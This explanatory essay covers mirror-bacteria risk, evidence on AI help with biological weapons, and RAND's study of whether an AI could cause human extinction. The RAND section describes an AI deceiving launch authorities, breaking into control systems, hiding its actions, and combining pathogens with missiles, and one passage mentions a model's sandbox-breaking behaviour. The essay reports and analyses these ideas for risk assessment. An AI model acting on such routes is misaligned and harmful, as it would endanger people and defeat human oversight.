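Outside the body, viruses called phages kill large numbers of bacteria. A phage has to attach to a cell and use its machinery to reproduce, and mirror machinery would not work with the phage's genes. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, another of the group, said in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he was absolutely certain mirror bacteria would resist normal phages. Adamala and colleagues say less firmly that mirror bacteria "may" also resist many of the microscopic animals and single-celled organisms that eat bacteria, and most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce.

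Whether mirror bacteria would persist in soil and water depends on whether these advantages outweigh the shortage of food. In slides from an April 2025 talk, published by the National Academies as *Mirror life* (2025), the group predicts that mirror bacteria would reproduce at a "somewhat lower" rate than ordinary bacteria and die at a "substantially lower" rate. Suppose that births and deaths balance in an ordinary species, and that its mirror version reproduces at a fraction *f* of the ordinary rate and dies at a fraction *m*. The mirror population grows if *f* is greater than *m*, and dies out if *f* is smaller. If ordinary cells divide once a day on average, a mirror strain with *f* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.25 would double about every three days, while one with *f* = 0.2 and the same death rate would disappear. Nobody has measured either number, and the forecast of a worldwide invasion depends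 on both.

If mirror bacteria established themselves, animals could carry them to new places, and the bacteria would evolve and diversify as they spread. People, animals and plants would then face repeated infection from their surroundings.

### Why isolation would protect people less

Mirror bacteria in the environment would not need human carriers, so people could not rely on measures that can work against an ordinary pandemic, such as avoiding one another or closing a remote island to ships and planes. Scientific American's *Deadly ‘reverse’ cells can destroy us unless scientists stop them* describes a hypothetical scientist who unknowingly takes mirror bacteria home from the laboratory. Her children carry them to school, and her cat carries them into the garden, where they grow in the soil and infect worms and insects. Contact tracing would find the children's classmates but would not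 detect the spread in the garden.

This would weaken most of the protections that help people survive other pandemics. The Sentinelese can drive away human visitors but not birds carrying the bacteria, and Australia and New Zealand could close their borders and still find the infection in their fields. Even if people avoided infection, they might lose crops and livestock. Good filters and other physical barriers should still work, since a mirror bacterium would be as large as an ordinary one. But people might need these barriers indefinitely, because mirror bacteria might stay in the soil permanently, whereas someone in a shelter can wait for an ordinary pandemic to end.

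The infection could end the species without killing everyone quickly. If it killed 10% of people of every age each year, for example, only 12% of children would live to 20. Women would have to bear about 16 children each to raise two adults, and most would die too young to have so many. At 2% a year, two-thirds of children would reach 20, and three births per woman would be enough. Either death rate would be a global catastrophe, but only the higher one would be likely to cause extinction if people found no protection. We can't tell from the experiments so far which rate is closer to the truth.

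Medicine might lower the death rate. Most antibiotics have a handedness too, and in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), WHO expects only a few existing ones to work. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) reports that a panel of experts convened by the British government was a little more hopeful and thought some current antibiotics could treat an infection. In *Danger in the mirror* (2026), Ireland reports computer simulations that suggest few would. Antibiotics also usually work with the patient's immune system, so even an effective drug might fail if the immune system did not respond.

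WHO thinks scientists could probably develop new drugs and vaccines, but would find it very hard to make and distribute them in time. Protecting wild plants and animals would probably be impossible. Scientists could in theory release mirror phages to kill the bacteria. According to the technical report, quoted by Micah Hanks of The Debrief, this might reduce the bacteria's numbers but had "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm.

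### How far the warning goes

Adamala and colleagues write that they "cannot rule out" a mirror bacterium that spreads through many ecosystems and causes fatal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". According to the National Academies slides, mirror bacteria could pose a risk to "a substantial fraction of multicellular life". Neither statement includes a probability. Humans could also be among the affected species without every human dying.

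Other accounts extend the warning to all life. An article in The Scientist is titled *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, although it quotes the microbiologist David Relman as speaking of "widespread extinctions". Ornes describes a worst case that threatens "every form of life on Earth". The original phrase refers to multicellular life, meaning animals, plants and other organisms made of many cells. It leaves out bacteria, which have no tissues for a mirror bacterium to infect. Ordinary bacteria might lose food or habitat to mirror bacteria, but that is a much weaker reason to expect all ordinary bacteria to disappear. The original warning is therefore about a possible mass extinction, not the sterilisation of Earth.

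Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, has said there is not enough information to estimate the risk definitively, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. The group also thinks that an organism that infected far fewer species and survived in far fewer places could still do unprecedented and irreversible damage.

### Would mirror bacteria starve?

The most direct challenge to the warning is about food. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports new modelling in which natural bacteria outcompete mirror bacteria in the wild. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes what seems to be the same study, which argues that mirror microbes would struggle because they could not use ordinary food. Other researchers replied that the study may underestimate the danger.

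The group had already accepted that mirror bacteria would be at a disadvantage in getting food, but it argues that they would have fewer enemies and could acquire a wider diet, either by evolving or because someone altered them. The Government Office for Science panel also thought they might evolve to use food of the opposite handedness. The panel was most worried about mirror organisms that live by photosynthesis, since they would not depend on an outside source of food. A model of bacteria that starve on the wrong sugars would hardly apply to these organisms.

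Even mirror bacteria that need to find food could survive in some places while losing to natural competitors on average. But if they could grow only inside animals and people, the infection would have to pass from host to host, much more like an ordinary disease, and isolation would protect people again. The modelling is therefore good news for human survival if it is right, although it does not show that an infected person would recover.

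### Would the immune system respond?

Critics of the immune argument point out that nature already contains some reversed molecules. Sugar chains called glycans occur in both forms, even in disease-causing microbes, and Ornes reports that the immune system can recognise both. Some bacteria also have outer coats made partly from right-handed amino acids. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, describe a vaccine based on the coat of the anthrax bacterium. The vaccine produced antibodies against these amino acids and helped immune cells swallow the bacteria.

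That result shows that the body can detect some mirror molecules. But the anthrax bacterium is otherwise mostly ordinary, so its other proteins can still alert the immune system. Imperiale and Casadevall think immune responses that need help from T cells would probably fail, because the body could not cut up mirror proteins to show to them. They conclude that mammals would have some defence, but not one we should count on. Hand also worries about how much damage an infection could do before the body detects it.

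The mismatch could also make mirror bacteria less harmful. According to the forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world*, the geneticist George Church told Wired in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people, but he later signed the warning. Many bacteria cause disease by invading cells or releasing toxins, which often requires bacterial and host molecules to fit together. The Government Office for Science panel said that nobody knows whether losing these abilities would outweigh the advantage of escaping immunity. It added that even a little growth could hurt the host by taking up oxygen, nutrients and space, as a tumour does. This supports the group's view that mirror bacteria would not need specialised ways of attacking the host to cause harm, but it does not show how many infections would be fatal.

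Mirror viruses would not pose a similar threat, because a virus can reproduce only inside a cell whose machinery works with its genes, and no ordinary cell's machinery would work with a mirror virus's genes.

### How much can anyone know in advance?

In September 2025 the US National Academies held a two-day workshop on mirror biology. The published record, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), lists basic questions participants still wanted answered, including how quickly the immune system would respond, whether mirror organisms could survive in nature, and whether predators would eat them. One speaker said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was missing. Another thought it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk. These were the views of individual speakers, and the workshop did not try to reach a consensus.

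Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist who took part, told Ornes that mirror bacteria are at "about position 382 on my list" of possible harms to humanity. He also said that so much is unknown that the risk is very difficult to assess, which makes such a low ranking hard to justify. Kevin Esvelt, who began studying mirror life in 2019 with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, says by contrast that nobody has made a serious case against the idea that mirror life could wipe out everything. He says the main uncertainty is which bacterium would do the most harm.

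Before the warning appeared, Relman and others asked leading ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists to find a mistake in the argument, and none of them could. This is some evidence that the argument is right, especially since several of these experts had professional reasons to want mirror life to be safe. But they checked the argument only on paper, and reasonable inferences could still be wrong because of a fact about soil or blood that nobody has measured.

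Scientists could measure some of these things without making a mirror organism. *Microbial Primer* suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, which by symmetry would show how well mirror bacteria might grow on ordinary nutrients. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, told Ireland that the next thing to test is whether the immune system would fail to detect mirror bacteria. His organisation has listed experiments that would not bring anyone closer to creating mirror bacteria. Good results could greatly reduce the uncertainty about each step, though the Government Office for Science panel thought that many risks would remain unclear unless mirror life existed.

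### How close it is, and the calls to stop

Adamala and colleagues think the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away and would require large investments. The National Academies slides give an estimate of 15 to 30 years at the present pace, or more than ten years with a $500 million to $1 billion effort. The British panel reported some agreement that mirror life was "at least decades away". Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, says creating it is far beyond present science.

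Nobody has yet built even an ordinary living cell from non-living parts. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota came closer with a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations, The Straits Times reports. It was neither a mirror cell nor alive in the usual sense. AI might speed up this work.

Mirror bacteria can exist only if people create them, and people would gain little by doing so. Their main practical use would be to make mirror molecules for medicine. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, which can make a drug last longer, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues do not trust safeguards such as a strain that can live only on a laboratory diet, because the strain might evolve, or someone might make a mistake or deliberately remove the safeguard. Once one laboratory had succeeded, others could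 copy its methods.

Several funders have therefore refused to support attempts to create mirror life. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to Ireland. In February 2026 WHO said that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm to people, animals, plants and the environment, but that mirror molecules on their own were not a focus of concern. It repeated the estimate that mirror life is at least a decade away and called that time an opportunity to pre-empt the risks, but did not call for a moratorium. A month later, *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to agree on what researchers should not do.

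These statements show that institutions now take the argument seriously, but add little independent evidence for it. WHO relies heavily on the 2024 analysis. The National Academies held their workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that members of the original group helped to found. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

Few scientists now defend making a living mirror organism, so most of the remaining disagreement is about the research that would lead up to one. Kate Adamala, the warning's first author, and others want that research to stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Zhu thinks mirror ribosomes could help produce useful medicines and are a long way from a living organism. Fady told Ireland that he would rather nobody made them, but could accept their use outside cells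 if researchers never took the next step.

In July 2026 the United States classified the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which cannot receive federal money. Scientists and officials met in Singapore on 28 and 29 September to develop further recommendations. There is still no binding worldwide ban, and The Straits Times notes that many existing restrictions apply only to funding, so they do not cover privately financed work.

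## AI-guided biological engineering

Estimates of the risk from engineered disease depend on how many people could make a dangerous agent and how harmful the worst agent could be. AI may increase both through two kinds of tool, which *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) treats separately.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text. They can explain a method or suggest why an experiment failed, and newer ones can also operate other software. Sandbrink argues that they might remove some of the barriers that held back earlier weapons programmes and help untrained people do laboratory work. They would mainly increase the number of people who could cause harm.

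Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or propose proteins, genomes or other biological parts. They are most useful to people who already know how to use the results. The worry is that they might let an expert make something more harmful than any natural pathogen, which would raise the maximum possible harm.

AI-enabled biological tools are already common. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 in 76 countries. Almost as many were released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used models trained on proteins to predict how well new variants would spread and escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Predictions of immune escape could in principle also help someone trying to make vaccines fail.

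### How each kind of help changes the risk

One can write the yearly risk that an engineered pandemic ends humanity as a product of four terms:

*N* × *s* × *g* × *e*

Here *N* is the number of serious attempts each year, *s* the chance that an attempt produces and releases a working agent, *g* the chance that the release grows into a global outbreak, and *e* the chance that nobody survives the outbreak. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the same structure but combine the first two terms.

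The numbers in this table are invented to show how the terms interact and are not estimates. Each row after the first changes one term and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Invented values | Chance of a global outbreak each year | Chance of extinction each year |
|---|---|---|
| Start: *N* = 1, *s* = 1%, *g* = 10%, *e* = 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| *N* rises to 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
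| *s* rises to 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| *g* rises to 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| *e* rises to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| *e* rises to 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A tenfold increase in any term raises the extinction risk tenfold, but some terms have much more room to rise. Neither *s* nor *g* can exceed 100%. If every attempt succeeded and every release went global, the extinction risk would reach 1 in 100,000 a year, but the world would also suffer a global outbreak every year, which governments would presumably act to prevent. The last row shows that a much deadlier agent could create the same extinction risk without any extra outbreaks.

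Chatbots mostly affect *N* and *s*, while design tools could affect *g* and *e*. For the agents people already know how to make, *e* seems very close to zero, because no known disease combines the widest reach, the highest death rate and the strongest resistance to treatment. A chatbot that helps ten times as many people make those agents could make a catastrophe ten times as likely and still leave extinction very unlikely.

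This division is too simple for two reasons. First, several agents released at about the same time would be deadlier than one, so more attempts could raise *e* as well as *N*. Second, the two kinds of tool can be used together, which Sandbrink warns could make more harmful agents possible and broadly accessible. In the invented example, ten attempts a year with *e* at 1 in 100 gives an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year.

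If more people could start a pandemic, it would also be more likely that at least one of them wanted everyone dead. In the earlier example, that chance was 5% with 50,000 people able to start one. If chatbots raised the number to 500,000, the chance would be 39%, though that person would still need a pathogen that nobody could survive.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on chatbots comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what someone could do without it. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models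 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

The participants spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

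The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

There were some signs of a benefit. The group with chatbots did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots made success less likely, to 2.62.

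Hong and colleagues suggest that models that outscore experts on written tests helped so little because novices could not recognise a wrong answer or didn't know what to ask next. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells.

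The trial was too small to show that chatbots gave no important help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A novice acting alone would have a harder time than the participants, who were given a laboratory, supplies and separate tasks that they never had to combine into one project.

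The trial's biggest limitation is that AI has since improved. The participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. They also think trained people may get more out of a chatbot, because they can check its answers, and we can learn little about them from this trial. Trained people are also a practical concern. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

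Better results for novices would still mainly raise *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The trial tested whether people could reproduce a virus with a known sequence, so it provides no evidence about whether anyone could design a worse one.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the probability in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, under several assumptions about what AI could do. The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers.

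| Assumption | Yearly risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and gene synthesis | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against attempts to get around their restrictions, and the law would require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove most of the added risk.

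The figures are rough. The median expert gave a slightly lower risk for an AI that enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus than for one that did well on a written test, though the first would be far more dangerous. Respondents probably found it hard to imagine the scenarios in detail, or treated success on the test as a sign that AI had become powerful in other ways.

OpenAI's o3 model passed the test by April 2025, matching the top virologists, while most forecasters had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, their forecast would put the yearly risk at 1.5% now. But Hong and colleagues gave participants in their trial access to o3 and saw no clear improvement in the main result. Passing the test turned out to be weaker evidence of practical help than the experts seem to have assumed.

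In a second survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast the result of that trial, then showed it to them. The median respondent expected 12% of novices to finish the core tasks without chatbots and 27% with them. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the chatbot group.

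After respondents saw the result, their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. (This survey also counted an outbreak that did a trillion dollars of damage.) Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Parry and colleagues then asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of novices succeeded with chatbots and 5% without. The median estimate rose to 0.7%.

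A fivefold improvement among novices thus roughly doubled the perceived risk. If novices accounted for all of the risk, it should have risen about fivefold, so the respondents must have thought that much of it came from other human causes, such as trained attackers, governments or laboratory accidents.

These surveys are about an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, a far smaller disaster than extinction. The common threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of 10% of humanity, is 8,300 times higher. COVID-19 killed millions of people, still far below that threshold.

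The curve that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for terrorism offers one way to connect the forecasts to extinction. It puts the yearly chance of an attack with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.32%, almost the same as the median expert's baseline. If attacks became five times as frequent, the yearly risk would be about 1.6%, close to the experts' figure for an AI that passes the virology test. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the risk of extinction from terrorism would then rise from 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 1,400 per century. The agreement between the curve and the forecasts is partly coincidence, since the survey also counts accidents. Even on assumptions that probably overstate the risk, AI help of this kind leaves the risk of extinction well below 1% per century.

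### What design tools could and could not do in 2025

The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) looks at the other kind of help. It divides the possible misuse of design tools into three tasks, from simplest to most difficult.

Existing tools could design toxins, but the committee expected the harm to stay local because a toxin doesn't spread from one victim to the next. It thought tools might be able to predict some features that make an existing pathogen more harmful. But they had too little data to learn from, and a pathogen's effect depends on evolution and many interactions within the host. No available tool could design a new virus from scratch. The committee thought developments leading to this ability would be the most serious way for AI to add to the risk of a pandemic.

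The shortage of data limits both of the harder tasks. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, learned from about 200,000 experimentally determined structures in a public database. No comparable dataset exists for what makes a virus spread or kill, and the committee knew of none that could be used to train a model to design a new virus.

Training data would be even scarcer for an agent capable of causing extinction. Natural genomes come from organisms that survived natural selection, and none of them has ever wiped out a species as widespread as ours. A model can combine or improve the patterns in its training data, but that data includes no disease that nobody survives. An attacker would also struggle to check whether such a design worked, since laboratory results may not predict how a disease would behave among billions of people.

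A design on a computer is also harmless until someone makes it. The committee found that design tools do not necessarily make production easier, although automated laboratories might. It therefore recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which governments watch for particular advances in data or AI and reassess the risk when one occurs.

### Viruses designed by AI

One of those advances was close to being achieved within months. In 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, described the first viruses with complete genomes written by an AI model. *Science* published their study in August 2026. The New York Times (2026) explains that the model, Evo, had learned patterns in DNA from about nine trillion genetic letters, much as a chatbot learns patterns in text.

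The viruses are bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. The team started with Phi X-174, an 11-gene phage that scientists have studied for nearly a century. Evo generated about 700,000 genomes, the team made 285 of the most promising, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of these viruses multiplied faster than Phi X-174.

The committee had recommended that governments assess the risk of weapons if a model could "predictably generate" a new virus able to reproduce. A success rate of one in 18, after the team had discarded nearly all the proposals, is hardly predictable, but it's high enough to be useful to a laboratory. The committee's statement that no tool could design a virus is now out of date, at least for small phages.

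The experiment does not show that AI can design a virus that would cause a human pandemic. The Oxford protein chemist Oliver Crook pointed out that the new phages are very similar to natural ones and rely on the same biology. The team tested whether the phages could infect and kill bacteria in a dish, which is much easier to measure than how a disease spreads between people or how many it kills. We also do not know whether Evo would succeed as often with other groups of viruses. The researchers say that Evo cannot produce a virus dangerous to people because they deliberately left viruses that infect humans, and similar ones that infect animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data.

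The team adopted that last protection voluntarily. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised the precaution but noted that researchers get no guidance on what to do. The US National Institutes of Health adopted a policy against high-risk experiments shortly before the study appeared, but the policy prohibits design work on a computer only if it involves "an entity of concern". Scientists have no agreed way to decide whether a virus that has never existed counts as one.

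The result makes it more plausible that design tools will eventually affect *g* or *e*, but it gives no basis for a numerical estimate. Earlier scepticism was partly about missing evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the existing studies of both chatbots and design tools as often speculative or limited in their methods. The phage study addresses some of that criticism because it is a real experiment, but it tested something far removed from a weapon.

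### Developers' thresholds for known and novel weapons

AI developers test their models for biological risk before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes the two thresholds the company uses. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the expert talent whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

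This is close to Sandbrink's distinction between wider access and worse agents. Anthropic's findings have followed the same pattern through several releases.

| Model | Date in 2026 | CB-1, known weapons | CB-2, novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | Reached | Not reached |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Reached | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Treated as reached | Not reached |
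| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | – | Not reached |

The June result comes from gentic.news, which also reports that Anthropic applied safeguards for both thresholds anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model had not improved on several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

The latest test results for Mythos 5.2, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, give some idea of these weaknesses. Teams of experts used the model to plan difficult scientific projects, and graders scored the results. The graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no team has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often exaggerated how new an idea was and cited papers that were only loosely relevant, so it did not replace the experts' judgement.

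Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he asks what score would have changed the company's conclusion. The outside reviewers at MCNAIR raised a related problem with the decision on Mythos 5.1, which depended heavily on evaluations run by people. Such evaluations are slow and expensive, and new models now appear every few weeks.

Anthropic also updated its threshold for novel weapons in its August *Risk Report* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The company said that its models may already give such actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. A model can therefore give more help than before without reaching the threshold.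 Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model might help a competent team make a novel weapon without being able to replace any of its members.

Neither threshold measures the risk of extinction. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, gives the standard for CB-1 as weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A weapon can meet that standard and leave billions of people alive. A "novel" weapon isn't necessarily deadlier than known ones, since a new toxin might kill fewer people than an old virus. If a future model crosses CB-2, that will be a reason to reassess the worst agent people could make, but it won't by itself show that anyone could make one that kills everyone.

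### What AI could do for defence

The same tools can help stop a pandemic, so not every advance in biological AI increases risk. The National Academies committee expected AI to improve disease surveillance, speed up the design of vaccines and antibodies, and help companies check orders for synthetic DNA. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) describes how models can analyse large amounts of data to find ways to prevent or treat disease.

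Attackers have an advantage once a contagious agent is loose, because it copies itself, while defenders have to make and deliver billions of vaccine doses. AI may shorten vaccine design without speeding up manufacturing much. Even if it cut 100 days from the 586 that COVID-19 vaccines took to reach a billion people, a disease that spread as fast as the Omicron variant would reach much of the world long before the vaccine did.

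To prevent extinction, however, defenders need to protect only some people. An effective vaccine that reached one person in a thousand in time would protect more than eight million people. Better surveillance could be even more valuable against a disease that spreads unnoticed, since it might warn remote islands to close their borders before the disease reached them. These defences would be weaker against mirror bacteria if the bacteria could persist in the soil.

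Safeguards on AI can also hinder this work. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strict limits on biology, while organisations that do beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. In August 2026 the company made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, because its filters had stopped too many harmless ones. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model still refused work in virology and toxicology, which matter for defence.

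Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about another 40% with Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, researchers lose less time to blocks and attackers get no more help than before, but outsiders would need to test Anthropic's claim.

Vetted access is a sensible compromise for a company that controls its own model, but it does not restrict models that anyone can download and alter, or design tools that other organisations release without similar checks. Controls on the physical step apply whichever model produced the design. That is a strong reason to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders, as the experts in the 2025 survey assumed. Such a law would not stop a government or anyone else able to make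 the DNA themselves.

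## The RAND study of whether AI could kill everyone

In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation famous for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined whether an AI could kill every human being if it tried. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have.

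The RAND researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They counted only extinction, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society, and assumed that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. They then examined how an AI might use three threats often called existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change. The usual alternative is to ask forecasters for a probability. Vermeer says their answers often fall between 0% and 10% by 2100, and he doubts that such numbers help anyone make policy.

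Leaving motives out was sensible, because we know much more about bombs and diseases than about what a future AI would aim for. The hypothesis is easy to refute in principle, since one convincing scenario is enough, but it is much harder to confirm. If three researchers study three methods and find that none clearly works, a fourth method might still work, and anyone who had found it would have a good reason not to publish the details.

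### Nuclear weapons

The team considered three ways AI might cause a nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government might give an AI a role in launch decisions. An AI might deceive the people who can order a launch, using false technical data or propaganda that makes a strike seem necessary. Or it might break into the control systems if safeguards were weak.

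The team thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Vermeer says there are too few weapons to irradiate all usable farmland, and that even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The first point agrees with rough estimates of how far fallout from today's weapons would spread. The second is weaker because researchers disagree about whether people would survive such an asteroid, so they might not survive a smaller disaster either.

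An AI trying to kill everyone would also choose different targets from a government at war, including cities in the Southern Hemisphere, where a nuclear winter would otherwise be milder. Such an attack still seems unlikely to kill everyone, but it would be worse than the wars that climate scientists have modelled.

### Disease

Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave far more survivors than the few thousand the team thought necessary. But the team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. Their view of the pathogens is more confident than the public evidence supports, since nobody has shown that such a combination is possible.

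Even then, some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them another way. The Sociable describes a scenario in which an AI uses drones to spread a virus. The team replied that, once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. They could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

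### Potent greenhouse gases

The team did not think ordinary climate change could kill everyone, even if an AI sped it up, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. That is less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year.

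This scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team called it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable. They kept the hypothesis because it was unclear what an AI would contribute. A government with a large enough chemical industry could presumably do the same without AI.

But the amount of gas looks too low. Sulphur hexafluoride, which insulates electrical equipment, is among the most potent greenhouse gases. On standard figures, 300 million tonnes would trap about 6.6 watts of extra heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts and eventually warms the world by about 3 degrees Celsius, so the gas would add about 5 degrees. That would be a global catastrophe, but people could still live in many places. Three times as much gas would add about 15 degrees if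 the effect stayed proportional, and feedbacks might push the warming higher. The world was nearly that warm about 50 million years ago, when mammals lived in the Arctic, though they did not depend on farms and had much longer to adapt.

The project would also be harder than the comparison with plastic suggests. Plastic comes mostly from oil and gas, which are plentiful, whereas sulphur hexafluoride is mostly fluorine. To make 300 million tonnes, an AI would need about as much fluorine as the world's fluorspar mines now produce in fifty years. Mining on that scale would be very hard to hide, as would the gas itself, which scientists can measure in the air at a few parts per trillion.

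### Several methods together

A determined attacker could combine methods. The RAND team point out that a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if missiles then struck the places where survivors had gathered.

If a disease left 800,000 people alive in 800 groups of 1,000, the world's 9,745 military warheads would be enough to aim 12 at each group. If the same people lived in 80,000 bands of ten, there would be only one warhead for every eight bands. Even in the first case, the AI would still need to find the survivors and launch missiles after the people who maintained them had died.

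### Four things an AI would need

From these scenarios, the team drew up a list of four requirements. Vermeer says in Scientific American that an AI without all four would fail:

- the aim of causing human extinction;
- control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough to succeed;
- the ability to carry on without people.

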